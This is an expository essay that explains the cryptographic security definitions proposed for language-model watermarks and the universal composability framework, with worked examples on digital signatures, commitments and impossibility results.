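# Ideal functionalities as specifications for language-model watermarks

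## What does a watermark for a language model promise, and to whom?

A watermark for a language model is a hidden statistical signal that a provider places in the model's text so that someone with the right key can recognise the text later. The alternatives have known weaknesses. A classifier that looks for differences between human and machine prose performs poorly on unfamiliar material, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and depends on differences that may shrink as models improve. A provider could instead store everything its model writes and search for matches, but it would then hold a record of every user's conversations. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) compares these options and describes SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google built into its Gemini models after a live test on nearly 20 million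 responses.

To prove what a watermark guarantees, cryptographers first need to define success. One way is to use an ideal functionality, a description of an imaginary trusted party whose behaviour defines what a task should achieve. For watermarks, this party might have seen everything the model wrote and be able to say whether any given text counts as the model's. Most of the literature instead defined several separate properties, and understanding them requires knowing how a model picks its words.

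### How a key leaves a trace in the text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, give the example of GPT-4, which has about 100,000 tokens and builds "watermarking" from "water", "mark" and "ing". At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the software draws a special token that ends the response. The prompt and preceding text determine the probabilities, so only the draw is random, and a watermark works by controlling the draw.

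*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) begins with a simple version that covers a single response. It assumes that the model has only two tokens, 0 and 1, which loses no generality because any larger vocabulary can be encoded in bits. The provider picks a secret list of numbers in advance, each uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Where the model gives probability p to a 1, the program outputs 1 if the secret number u for that position is at most p, and 0 otherwise. Since u is at most p with probability exactly p, a user who does not know the list sees the same distribution of text as without the watermark.

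The detector has the text and the list but usually not the prompt, so it cannot recompute p. It does not need to. It gives each 1 in the text a score of ln(1/u) and each 0 a score of ln(1/(1−u)), and adds the scores up. In text that has nothing to do with the list, the average score is exactly 1 per bit. In marked text a 1 occurs only where u was at most p, which pushes ln(1/u) up, and the average becomes

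1 + ln 2 · H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice in bits, a measure of how uncertain the model was.

An example shows how much depends on that last term. If a text has 200 bits and each is a fair coin flip for the model, marked text scores about 339 on average and unrelated text 200, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the two are easy to separate. If the model is instead 99 per cent sure of every bit, the expected gap falls to about 11, which is too small to detect reliably, and if it is certain of every bit, the text cannot carry a mark.

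The provider also can't reuse the fixed list without risking detection, because the same prompt would then produce the same response word for word, and any user could notice. Christ and colleagues replace the list with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and give it a label unique to each response as input. The label is the opening of the response itself, which the program samples with genuine randomness until it contains enough entropy that no two responses are likely to share it. The detector tests every possible opening of a text as the label. SynthID-Text instead derives its random seed from the key and a hash of the four most recent tokens, then uses keyed random scores to choose among candidate tokens in a small tournament.

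### Three algorithms and their keys

In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) describe a watermarking scheme as three algorithms, (Gen, Wat, Ver). Gen makes a watermarking key and a verification key. Wat takes the watermarking key and a prompt and returns a marked response. Ver takes the verification key and any text, and returns 1 if it classifies the text as marked and 0 if not.

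Under secret-key detection, the provider keeps both keys, and outsiders can at most submit texts and learn the verdicts, which cryptographers call oracle access. Under public-key detection, the provider publishes the verification key, so anyone can run Ver, and an attacker can study the key. The better choice depends on the use. A provider that wants to keep its own model's output out of its next training set has no reason to publish the verification key, and Lin and colleagues note that a few false positives would do little harm there. A teacher who wants to check essays without asking the provider needs the public key.

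Gen also takes as input a number λ, the security parameter, which sets the size of the keys and the level of security. The guarantees hold against efficient adversaries, meaning any algorithm whose running time stays below some polynomial in λ. They can fail only with negligible probability, which shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as λ grows. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not, because an attacker with that chance of success per attempt could expect to succeed within polynomially many attempts.

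In the scheme of Christ and colleagues, a larger λ makes false alarms rarer but requires marked text to be longer before it can be reliably detected. For text of L bits, the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds L, the expected score for unrelated text, by more than λ√L. Their tail bound implies that, for each opening the detector tests, unrelated text crosses this threshold with probability at most about (4/5)^λ, or two in ten billion when λ is 100. At that λ, even if every bit of the marked text were a fair coin flip, its expected score would not cross the threshold until the text reached about 21,000 bits.

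### Four guarantees and the people they protect

Undetectability means that no efficient observer without the keys can tell the watermarked model from the original, however many prompts the observer tries and even if each prompt depends on earlier answers. Formally, the observer gets access either to the original model or to Wat under a fresh key, and the probability that the observer answers "watermarked" may differ only by a negligible amount between the two cases. A student who asks for an essay, dislikes it, and asks again in different words therefore gets essays as good as they would have been without the watermark, on any measure of quality that a computer can evaluate efficiently. If the essays did worse on such a measure, an observer could use it to tell the two models apart. Some earlier watermarks fail this test because they favour a keyed half of the vocabulary at each step, a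 bias that Christ and colleagues point out is visible in the output.

Undetectability applies only to those without the keys, since anyone who holds the verification key can run Ver and detect the mark. Publishing that key therefore ends undetectability in the strict sense, but the text remains as good as before for every purpose that does not involve the key.

Now suppose that the student copies several paragraphs, changes some words and adds an introduction. The teacher relies on robustness, the guarantee that text close to a watermarked output is still detected. Lin and colleagues define "close" using a closeness predicate, a yes-or-no rule for whether two strings are similar enough to count as versions of the same text. Their main example accepts two strings of equal length that differ in at most a fixed fraction of positions. A scheme is robust for a given predicate if no efficient attacker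 can use responses from Wat to produce a text that Ver rejects even though it contains a long enough stretch close to one of those responses. The choice of predicate determines which edits the guarantee covers. The equal-length rule handles substituted words well, but a single inserted word can shift everything after it out of alignment.

Robustness also needs a condition on entropy, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. Any fixed text, such as the Gettysburg Address, should count as unmarked. If a user asks the model for the Gettysburg Address and the model recites it correctly, the response is the same string, so it has to count as unmarked too. Every definition of robustness therefore exempts responses generated with too little randomness. The same exemption applies to completeness, the special case in which nobody has edited the text.

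The third person to protect is a human author whom a detector might wrongly flag. Christ and colleagues recall that heuristic detectors had already led to false accusations against students, more often against non-native writers of English. Soundness requires that text produced independently of the watermark keys is not flagged. Formally, if the text is fixed before the keys are drawn, Ver must accept it with only negligible probability. This guarantee does not depend on how the author writes, which is a clear advantage over classifiers.

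Soundness depends on the author having had no contact with the watermarked model. A student who reads a model's draft and then writes something quite different has seen text that depends on the keys, so soundness no longer covers the student's essay. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, consider the usual definition too narrow for this reason. So much model text is in circulation that we can hardly assume people have never seen any.

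The last case is a provider framed for text its model never produced. An attacker collects marked responses, studies them together with the detector's verdicts or the public key, and composes a harmful text that carries the provider's mark. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's text depends on the keys. Lin and colleagues therefore define unforgeability, which requires that an attacker who has seen watermarked text cannot produce flagged text that is far from every real output. The same guarantee protects the student who rewrote the draft from scratch. Ordinary digital signatures are stricter and treat any change to a signed message as invalid. If a watermark did that, changing a single word would turn a copied essay into a forgery, and robustness would be impossible. When robustness and unforgeability use the same closeness predicate, together they require Ver to accept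 a text exactly when it is close to something the attacker received from the model.

### Why separate guarantees are hard to compare

Terms that are clear within one paper often mean different things across papers, and the terms for preserving quality are probably the worst case. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) calls a scheme distortion-free if a single response has exactly the distribution it would have had without the mark. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) applies the term to a rule that preserves the distribution of each token, and argues that the guarantee fails when keys repeat. In *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024), the term means that an observer cannot distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one even by making many queries, each depending on the last,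 which is the same as undetectability. Dathathri and colleagues criticize this confusion and rank the definitions by how much text they apply to, from a single token up to many sequences. They used the single-sequence version in their own experiments, and accepted that responses to the same prompt would vary somewhat less.

The difference between one query and many matters because the fixed list of secret numbers preserves the distribution of one response perfectly, yet a user can expose it by asking the same question twice. This is why *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) can list the scheme from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* as detectable without contradicting that paper. Neither guarantee implies the other. Exact equality for one response holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power, while undetectability covers many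 responses but only against efficient observers. Song and Shahabi consider the many-query guarantee the relevant one because people rarely stop at one question, and that seems right for a chatbot.

Robustness has a similar split, which according to Song and Shahabi went largely unnoticed until Cohen and colleagues raised it. Non-adaptive robustness concerns an editor who chooses one prompt, receives one response and edits it. Adaptive robustness concerns an editor who has seen earlier outputs and can use them to choose the next prompt or edit. A scheme can have the first property without the second. An early version of the paper by Cohen and colleagues claimed that the first implied the second for certain schemes, but Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn found the flaw and supplied a counterexample.

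We can alter Wat in an undetectable, sound and non-adaptively robust scheme so that it runs the detector on each prompt before answering. If the prompt is marked, Wat answers with plain text from the original model. Otherwise, it answers with marked text as usual. The altered scheme is just as robust in the non-adaptive sense, because soundness gives an editor who has seen no output practically no chance of writing a marked prompt. It is also still undetectable, since both kinds of answer look like the original model's. But anyone can now get an unmarked response with two queries, without editing a word, by asking for a text and then pasting it back in as the next prompt.

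The example shows that one definition does not imply the other, but it is not evidence against any real scheme, since nobody proposes to build such a model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir is adaptively robust, at least where the user copies a sufficiently random stretch word for word. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) studies error-correcting codes whose codewords look like random bits, which are a building block for watermarks. It divides robustness further, into four kinds, according to whether the attacker holds the encoding key and whether the attacker can query the decoder.

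Definitions of the remaining conditions vary as well. Cohen and colleagues count five measures of entropy in earlier work and four accounts of which edits a mark should survive, and they propose a common vocabulary based on blocks of text. Even the meaning of "soundness" is not entirely fixed, since *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) treats soundness and unforgeability as one property under a joint name. A reader who knows that two schemes are both "robust, sound and distortion-free" may therefore know very little about which of them would protect the student, the teacher or the provider.

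Alrabiah and colleagues described the behaviour of an ideal code rather than add to what they call "a growing list of separately defined properties". Song and Shahabi apply the idea to watermarks through ideal attribution mechanisms, which are fixed rules for determining, from a complete log of a model's prompts and responses, which texts count as the model's. Both approaches reverse the usual order of work, and both raise the question of whether one can first state what the detector should output for every text and only then judge schemes by how closely they match it.

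## How does universal composability specify a task before a protocol for it exists?

Cryptographers faced this question in designing protocols long before it arose for watermarks. A protocol is a set of programs that several parties run on their own machines, exchanging messages to do a job together. In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proposed comparing a protocol with an imaginary arrangement in which all the parties give their inputs to someone they trust, who computes the results and returns them. The protocol is secure if any damage an attacker can do to it would also be possible in the imaginary arrangement.

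Universal composability is a demanding version of this idea. Canetti (2000) introduced it in *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* as a single way to specify signatures, encryption, key exchange and many other tasks. Several revisions of the paper under its later title, *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001), changed many details but kept the general approach.

The framework has three parts. The specification describes what the trusted party does. The test determines whether a protocol meets the specification. The composition theorem guarantees that a protocol passing the test can replace the trusted party inside a larger system.

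### The specification is a program for the trusted party

In this framework an ideal functionality takes the form of a program that receives inputs from the parties, returns outputs to them, and can remember what happened earlier. One of Canetti's smallest examples specifies an authenticated channel from one party to another. If we call the sender Alice and the receiver Bob, it has two instructions:

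- When Alice submits a message, record it and send a copy to the attacker.
- When the attacker returns a message, check that it is on record, and if so deliver it to Bob.

These two lines determine everything the channel guarantees. Bob never receives a message that Alice did not send. The attacker reads every message and can delay it, drop it or deliver it twice. A designer who also wanted secrecy would change the first instruction so that the attacker learned only the message's length. Any leak or outside influence that the designer tolerates must appear in the program as an explicit exchange with the attacker.

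Neither instruction mentions keys, encryption or any other technique, so a designer can write both without knowing how to build such a channel or whether building one is possible.

### The test compares two worlds

In the real world, Alice and Bob run the protocol while an attacker reads and interferes with their messages. Another program, the environment, represents everything outside the protocol, including the users, other software, and other protocols running at the same time. The environment chooses Alice's and Bob's inputs, sees their outputs, and can exchange information with the attacker at any moment. The programs take turns, each running until it sends something to another, so the model treats simultaneous events as a sequence whose order the attacker can influence.

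In the ideal world, Alice's and Bob's programs only pass their inputs to the functionality and return its outputs. The simulator replaces the attacker. All it learns about the task is what the functionality discloses, and it can influence the task only where the functionality allows. Like the attacker, it exchanges information with the environment.

At the end the environment outputs a single bit, which we can read as its guess about which world it was in. A protocol π realises a functionality F if, for every efficient attacker A, there is an efficient simulator S such that for every efficient environment E the difference

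| Pr[E outputs 1 with π and A] − Pr[E outputs 1 with F and S] |

is negligible. The order of "every" and "there is" matters. The designer may tailor the simulator to the attacker, but the same simulator must then work for all environments.

Badertscher, Maurer and Tackmann explain in *On Composable Security for Digital Signatures* why this amounts to security. The simulator translates any attack on the protocol into an attack on the functionality, and the functionality is secure by definition. The argument therefore depends on defining the functionality correctly, and cryptographers have found faults in published functionalities, including early ones for signatures.

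The authenticated channel shows how the test works. Suppose first that Alice's program sends messages with no protection. The environment gives Alice the message "pay 10 euros", and the attacker changes it on the way to "pay 1,000 euros". The environment outputs 1 if Bob receives a message Alice never sent, which always happens in the real world. It never happens in the ideal world, because the functionality checks its record before delivering anything. The probability that the environment outputs 1 therefore differs by 1 between the two worlds, whatever the simulator does, so the protocol fails.

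Now suppose Alice attaches a digital signature to each message, a string that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. Bob already has Alice's public key and ignores any message without a valid signature. The real attacker sees signatures on the network, but the functionality doesn't produce any, so the simulator has to supply them. It generates its own key pair, runs a private copy of the attacker, and gives that copy a signed version of each message the functionality reveals. When the copy forwards a correctly signed message to Bob, the simulator tells the functionality to deliver that message.

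The environment can detect a difference only if the attacker forges a signature. In that case the real Bob would accept a message that the functionality would not deliver. With a secure signature scheme, forgery has negligible probability, so the signed protocol realises the channel.

The same protocol fails against the version of the channel that keeps messages secret. The environment can pick one of two equal-length messages at random, give it to Alice, and ask the attacker which one she sent. The real attacker sees the message on the network and always answers correctly. The simulator knows only the length and is right half the time, so the probabilities of a correct answer differ by 1/2. We therefore can't call a protocol secure or insecure until we say which functionality it should realise.

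*iUC*, by Camenisch, Krenn and colleagues, compares several later frameworks, which differ in how they limit running time, identify sessions and handle shared data. The frameworks it describes all use the same basic test, in which a protocol is as good as its specification if no environment can tell the two apart. Researchers have applied this test to network time protocols, the OAuth login standard and privacy in email.

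### Why the environment takes part throughout

An earlier definition, which Canetti also developed, can be written with an environment that acts only twice, supplying inputs before the run and collecting outputs afterwards. That is enough for protocols that run alone or one after another, but Canetti notes that some natural protocols that meet this definition become insecure when an attacker coordinates just two simultaneous runs.

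The Needham–Schroeder protocol is meant to let two people confirm each other's identity by exchanging random numbers, encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read them. Lowe discovered a well-known attack that uses information from one run of the protocol in another. *On Symbolic Analysis of Cryptographic Protocols* (Patil, 2005) describes the attack.

Alice starts a session with Mallory, who is dishonest. Mallory decrypts Alice's opening message, encrypts it again for Bob, and uses it to start a second session in Alice's name. Bob replies with a new random number that only Alice can decrypt. Mallory forwards the reply to Alice, who takes it for Mallory's answer. She decrypts it and sends the number back encrypted for Mallory. Mallory passes the number to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice.

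The attack depends on moving information between two sessions before either has finished. In an analysis of Bob's session, Alice's session is part of the environment. An environment that could not send or receive messages between the session's first input and last output could not represent the attack.

Continuous interaction also makes the test harder to pass. In many older proofs, a simulator that could not handle the response to a message could "rewind" the attacker to an earlier state and try a different message. But the simulator cannot rewind the environment, which stands for people and programs that have already seen the first message. Designers therefore need other proof techniques, and for some functionalities no protocol exists without extra assumptions.

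In the 2013 revision, Canetti states that the definition is equivalent to one in which the simulator may depend on the environment. It is also enough to consider a single attacker that only relays messages between the environment and the protocol, because the environment can itself carry out any efficient strategy that a cleverer attacker could use. A designer therefore needs to construct a simulator for only that one attacker.

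### The guarantee under composition

Suppose a payment system uses the authenticated channel many times. Its designer can first analyse the system as if a trusted party delivered the messages, and later replace that party with the signed protocol. The composition theorem gives the conditions under which this replacement is safe.

Let ρ be a protocol that calls a functionality F, and let π be a protocol that realises F. Canetti writes ρ^(F→π) for the protocol ρ with each call to F replaced by a call to π. By the composition theorem, for every attacker on ρ^(F→π) there is a simulator for ρ such that no environment can tell the two systems apart. In particular, if ρ realises a functionality G using F, then ρ^(F→π) realises G without F.

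The proof turns any failure of the larger system into a failure of π. Suppose ρ calls F only once. Since π realises F, the attacker that only relays messages to and from π has a simulator. For any attacker A on the larger system, we can then build a simulator that runs A as usual but passes whatever A does to the subroutine through the simulator for π.

Suppose an environment E could still tell the two larger systems apart. We could then build a new environment that internally runs E, A and all of ρ except the subroutine, and sends calls to the subroutine outside. If π answers those calls, E interacts with the larger system that uses π. If F and its simulator answer them, E interacts with the larger system that uses F. The new environment outputs whatever E outputs, so it can tell π from F exactly as well as E can tell the larger systems apart, which contradicts the assumption that π realises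 F.

This proof needs an environment that can interact throughout the execution. The larger protocol may call the subroutine partway through, and its next message may depend on the answer. An environment limited to one round of inputs and outputs could not run such a protocol inside itself.

When there are many calls, we can replace them one at a time. If each replacement changes the environment's output probability by at most ε, then k replacements change it by at most kε. For example, if ε is 2^(−100) and there are about a million calls, the total change is at most about 2^(−80). Efficient systems make only polynomially many calls, so if the error per call is negligible, the total error is too, as long as a single polynomial bounds the running times of all the simulators.

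The basic theorem assumes that the copies of π are independent, so each session needs new keys. Patil calls this "a rather onerous requirement", since in practice people use one signature key for years. Canetti's 2004 MIT course, *Selected Topics in Cryptography*, presents an extension for sessions that share a key. To reuse a signature key across sessions, the signer only needs to include the session's identifier in every signed message, so that a signature from one session is useless in another.

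A designer could write an ideal functionality to state a goal clearly, then choose an easier test than universal composability. The specification would be just as clear, but the composition theorem would no longer apply, so the designer would need a separate argument for using the protocol in a larger system. The earlier definition with the two-step environment, for example, also compares a protocol with a trusted party, but its weaker test guarantees security only for protocols that do not overlap.

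### Digital signatures as a worked example

Digital signatures are the standard cryptographic task closest to watermarks. A signature scheme has algorithms for making keys, signing and verifying, much like Gen, Wat and Ver. The main difference is that a signature is a separate string that accompanies the message, while a watermark is part of the text.

Working signature schemes came before the specification. They existed by the late 1970s, and in 1988 Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest published the security definition that Badertscher and colleagues describe as still the most widely used. The definition is a game in which the attacker receives the verification key and can request signatures on any messages. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message for which it never requested one. A scheme is existentially unforgeable if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible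 probability. The ideal functionality came more than a decade later, but it refers to no scheme and would have made sense before any existed.

In the MIT lectures, Canetti starts with the simplest functionality. It records every message the signer signs, and when someone asks about a message, it reports whether that message is on record. Canetti rejects this version as "too ideal" because it has no verification keys or signatures, and any real protocol has to get both to the verifier. Badertscher and colleagues later returned to the simple version, which they call a repository. They argue that one can describe the delivery of keys and signatures separately and leave both out of what users see.

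The usual functionality keeps the log and adds the strings. *Universally Composable Signatures, Certification and Authentication* (Canetti, 2003) corrected the original 2001 version, and Patil reproduces the corrected version in full. The corrected version accepts three kinds of call.

The signer requests a key, and the functionality forwards the request to the attacker. The attacker replies with any string v. The functionality records v as the signer's verification key and gives it to the signer.

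To sign a message m, the signer submits m, and the attacker chooses a string σ to serve as the signature. If the functionality's log already lists σ as an invalid signature for m, the functionality returns an error and halts. Otherwise, it adds the entry (m, σ, v, 1) to the log, where 1 means valid, and returns σ to the signer.

Anyone can request verification by submitting a message m, a signature σ and a key v′. The attacker proposes a verdict, but the functionality adopts it only if none of the first three rules below applies. *Universally Composable Termination Analysis of Tendermint* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the names in the last column for the guarantees behind those three rules.

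| Condition, checked in this order | Verdict | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| v′ is the signer's key, and the log lists σ as a valid signature on m | Accept | Completeness |
| v′ is the signer's key, the signer is honest, and the log has no valid signature on m | Reject | Unforgeability |
| The log already has a verdict for the same m, σ and v′ | Repeat that verdict | Consistency |
| None of the above | Adopt the attacker's proposal and log it | None |

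The attacker chooses the keys and signatures because the specification should not fix what these strings look like. Different schemes produce different strings, which don't even have to be random. The functionality's protection comes from its log, so even an attacker who has chosen every string cannot get it to accept a message that an honest signer never signed. However, letting the attacker choose also means that it sees every message and signature, which is a problem if the signer wants to keep them secret.

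The last rule leaves three situations to the attacker. In the first, an honest signer has signed m, but someone presents a different string as the signature. The attacker decides whether that string is valid, because the signer did approve the message. The game of Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest doesn't count this as a forgery either, since a win requires a new message. Patil describes a stricter notion, strong unforgeability, under which a new signature on an old message is also a forgery. In the second situation, the verifier uses the wrong key, and the functionality guarantees only that repeated requests get the same answer. In the third, the attacker controls the signer.

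In an honest verification, Alice requests a key, the attacker chooses the string 7F3A, and the functionality gives it to Alice. Alice then signs "pay 10 euros". The attacker chooses 91C2 as the signature, and the functionality logs ("pay 10 euros", 91C2, 7F3A, 1). Bob receives the message and signature and submits them with the key 7F3A. The attacker proposes rejecting the signature, but the functionality accepts it because the entry is in its log.

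Now suppose Mallory changes the message to "pay 1,000 euros", attaches the string 5D0E, and sends both to Bob. Bob submits them with the correct key, and this time the attacker proposes to accept. The log has no valid signature on "pay 1,000 euros", and Alice is honest, so the functionality rejects the message and logs the verdict as ("pay 1,000 euros", 5D0E, 7F3A, 0). It would have done the same for any string Mallory attached. If Alice later signs "pay 1,000 euros", the attacker has to choose a string other than 5D0E, or the functionality finds the earlier rejection and halts.

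### When does a real scheme realise the signature functionality?

Any signature scheme becomes a protocol when the signer runs the scheme's key-generation and signing algorithms and each verifier runs its verification algorithm. Canetti proves that this protocol realises the functionality if and only if the scheme is existentially unforgeable, accepts its own signatures and gives consistent answers. A deterministic verification algorithm guarantees consistent answers.

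One direction of the proof turns a forger into an environment. Suppose a forger wins the game one time in a hundred. The environment runs the forger, gives it Alice's verification key, and has Alice sign whatever messages the forger requests. When the forger produces a signature on a new message, the environment has it verified and outputs 1 if it is accepted. This happens about one time in a hundred in the real world but never in the ideal world, because the functionality rejects every message that Alice did not sign. No simulator can remove this difference, so the protocol does not realise the functionality.

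The other direction needs only a very simple simulator. When the functionality requests a key, a signature or a verdict, the simulator runs the scheme's own key-generation, signing or verification algorithm, respectively. The two worlds then look the same until someone submits a signature that the real algorithm accepts on a message the honest signer never signed.

An environment that can tell the worlds apart must cause this event with more than negligible probability, so we can use it as a forger. We run it, get the signatures it requests from the signer in the game, and check every signature it submits for verification. The first one that is valid for an unsigned message is a forgery. If the scheme is existentially unforgeable, no such environment exists.

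The theorem shows that a scheme satisfies the game-based definition exactly when it realizes the functionality. Unlike the game, the functionality can be called by other protocols. Canetti uses it to build an authenticated channel that carries a single message. Alice signs the message together with Bob's name. Bob looks up Alice's key in a public registry, which is also an ideal functionality, and verifies the signature. With ideal signatures, the simulation is perfect and needs no assumption about what attackers can compute. That assumption is needed only when the designer replaces the ideal signatures with a real scheme, which the composition theorem allows.

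Researchers still use the functionality in this way. Dong and colleagues combine it with functionalities for broadcasting, timing and recovery after a crash to specify Tendermint, a protocol that lets the computers running a blockchain agree on the next block. *Universally Composable Server-Supported Signatures for Smartphones* (Snetkov, Vakarjuk and Laud, 2026) defines new functionalities for signatures that a phone and a server produce together. Its example is Smart-ID, a service that more than three million people in several European countries use to log in and sign documents.

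## What happened when cryptographers wrote the specification first?

Signature schemes that people already trusted turned out to realise the functionality, but commitments did not go as well. A commitment is the digital version of a sealed envelope. Alice puts a bit inside and hands the envelope to Bob. He can't see the bit until she helps him open it (hiding), and she can't change it in the meantime (binding). Two people can use a commitment to toss a coin by telephone. Alice commits to a bit, Bob announces a bit, and Alice opens hers. The coin is heads if the bits match.

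### A two-line specification that two parties cannot meet

Researchers had studied commitment protocols for about two decades when Canetti and Fischlin, in *Universally Composable Commitments* (2001), wrote an ideal functionality for the task. They started from the envelope and ignored how any existing protocol worked:

- When Alice submits a bit, record it and tell Bob and the attacker that she has committed. Ignore any later attempt to commit.
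- When Alice asks to open, send the recorded bit to Bob and the attacker.

Bob learns nothing about the value before Alice opens her commitment because he gets only a receipt, and Alice can't change the value because the functionality has recorded it. The functionality also rules out an attack that older definitions did not fully cover. In a sealed-bid auction, a dishonest bidder might turn Alice's unopened commitment into a commitment to a related bid without learning what she bid. The usual definition forbids this only for other copies of the same protocol, and Canetti and Fischlin point out that an attacker could still transfer the value into a different commitment protocol.

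No protocol between Alice and Bob alone can realise this modest-looking specification, even if the network reliably identifies the sender of every message. The theorem covers all such protocols except those that practically never finish when both parties are honest.

The proof assumes that some protocol realises the functionality. Alice is dishonest, but only in that she forwards messages from the environment. The environment secretly picks a random bit b and runs the honest committer's program for b, so Bob sees a normal commitment. Once he acknowledges it, the environment opens the commitment through Alice and checks that Bob outputs b.

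In the ideal world, the simulator acts for Alice. The functionality sends Bob his receipt only after the simulator submits a bit b, and it later gives Bob that same bit. If the bit is wrong, the environment can distinguish the ideal world from the real one. The simulator must therefore work out b from the commitment messages alone, before the commitment is opened, and it can't rewind the environment to get more information.

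But the simulator is an efficient program, so Bob can run it too. Suppose Alice is now honest and Bob is not. He feeds her messages to a private copy of the simulator, sends her its replies, and waits for the copy to submit a bit. That bit is almost certainly Alice's. In the ideal world, nobody can guess an unopened bit with probability better than 1/2. An environment can therefore easily tell the two worlds apart, so the protocol does not realise the functionality.

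This argument doesn't depend on the protocol's details, so a designer who knows it can stop searching for a cleverer protocol. It also shows that the simulator needs some ability that a dishonest Bob lacks, and the designer has to decide where that ability will come from.

### What a shared string changes

One source is a common reference string, which is drawn from a specified distribution before the protocol starts and which everyone can read. The functionality does not use the string, so the simulator may choose it in the ideal world. Canetti and Fischlin's first protocol is an example where this choice gives the simulator an advantage.

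The protocol builds on an earlier scheme by Naor. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches n random bits into 4n bits that look random. Bob sends Alice a random string σ of 4n bits. Alice picks a random r and sends G(r) to commit to 0, or G(r) ⊕ σ to commit to 1, where ⊕ flips the bits of G(r) wherever σ has a 1. To open the commitment, she reveals her bit and r. Bob can't tell the two kinds of commitment apart, because both look random. Alice could cheat only if she found r₀ and r₁ with G(r₀) ⊕ G(r₁) = σ. There are 2^(2n) pairs of inputs and 2^(4n) possible strings σ, so such a pair exists with probability at most 2^(−2n).

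If σ is moved into the reference string, a simulator that chooses the string can pick r₀ and r₁ first and set σ = G(r₀) ⊕ G(r₁). It then sends G(r₀) as the commitment. It can open this as 0 by revealing r₀, or as 1 by revealing r₁, since G(r₁) ⊕ σ = G(r₀). This lets the simulator commit for an honest Alice before it knows her bit.

The simulator also has to determine which bit a dishonest Alice committed to. Canetti and Fischlin use a separate generator for each bit value and put a public key for each generator in the reference string. Each key has a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes it easy to recognise that generator's outputs. Anyone with the trapdoors can tell a commitment to 0 from a commitment to 1. The simulator has them because it made the string, but the real Bob doesn't, so he can no longer learn Alice's bit by running the simulator himself.

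Canetti and Fischlin say that the model requires full trust in whoever makes the real string. That person could keep the trapdoors and read every committed bit, or plant a σ that allows cheating. The first protocol also uses a fresh piece of the string for each bit. When Canetti taught these constructions at MIT, one listener objected that "we would need a really long reference string". A second protocol reuses one short string for any number of commitments, though it may need stronger assumptions. Canetti and Fischlin had to write a separate functionality for it, because the composition theorem requires each copy of a protocol to have its own string.

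Other ways around the impossibility also give the simulator an advantage or change who takes part. Alice and Bob can enlist helpers, provided that a majority of the participants are honest. The designer can also relax the test, as Canetti, Lin and Pass did in *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions* (2010). Their notion of security holds under composition and needs no trusted infrastructure beyond authenticated communication. It implies security with a simulator that may run for longer than any efficient attacker, so a dishonest Bob can't imitate it. The guarantee is weaker because achieving against the functionality what an attacker achieves against the protocol could take more computing power than the attacker has.

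### Would a more lenient specification have worked?

*Games and the Impossibility of Realizable Ideal Functionality* (2006), by Datta, Derek and colleagues, shows that a whole class of versions of this functionality also has no realisation, including versions that tolerate some harmless interference.

The cryptographers first had to define an "ideal" functionality, which they believed nobody had done precisely. Their definition builds on the existing security games. A functionality is ideal for a list of game-based properties if it works correctly with high probability and satisfies the security properties even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They reasoned that a trusted party should be secure by construction, without relying on some problem being hard to compute. The signature functionality fits because it checks its log and rejects an unsigned message however powerful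 the attacker is. Canetti and Fischlin's envelope also meets the definition.

Many functionalities can be ideal for the same game. A signature functionality may reveal to the attacker which messages the signer has signed, or keep them secret, and both versions are ideal for the usual game. For commitments, one version might let the attacker change the name of the committer. Another might let the attacker change the bit after guessing a secret number that the functionality holds, which almost never happens. By the theorem, no terminating two-party protocol realises any ideal functionality for bit commitment, including these, unless the parties have a suitable setup.

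The proof replaces the two ends of a supposed protocol one after the other. If the protocol realises an ideal functionality F, we can replace Alice's program with a copy of F and a simulator without causing any change that Bob's program can detect. We can likewise replace Bob's program with a second copy of F and another simulator. Alice and Bob now each have a private copy of F, and the copies communicate only through public messages, so no trusted party connects Alice and Bob any more.

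This leaves an ordinary two-party protocol that inherits perfect hiding and perfect binding from F. No such protocol exists, because if the messages contain no information about the bit, they are equally compatible with 0 and 1, and a committer with unlimited computing power can find a valid opening for either.

The result extends to any functionality from which one could build a perfectly hiding and perfectly binding commitment. Datta and colleagues give two examples:

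- **Symmetric encryption.** The properties are secrecy against an attacker who can request decryptions, and a guarantee that nobody can make a valid ciphertext except by running the encryption algorithm. If users may reveal a key after using it, a ciphertext can serve as the envelope and the key as the means of opening it.
- **Group signatures.** Any member of a group can sign anonymously, and a manager can later identify the signer. The properties are anonymity even against someone who holds every signing key, and traceability even if the manager is dishonest. In a group of two, the signer's identity can encode the committed bit.

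Real schemes satisfy the game-based versions of all these properties under standard assumptions. Schemes can therefore satisfy a list of properties without being able to realise a functionality that guarantees the list perfectly. The theorem still holds if the parties have a trusted authority that certifies their public keys, but it fails if they have a common reference string, as Canetti and Fischlin's protocols show. Datta and colleagues did not determine exactly which other setups would help.

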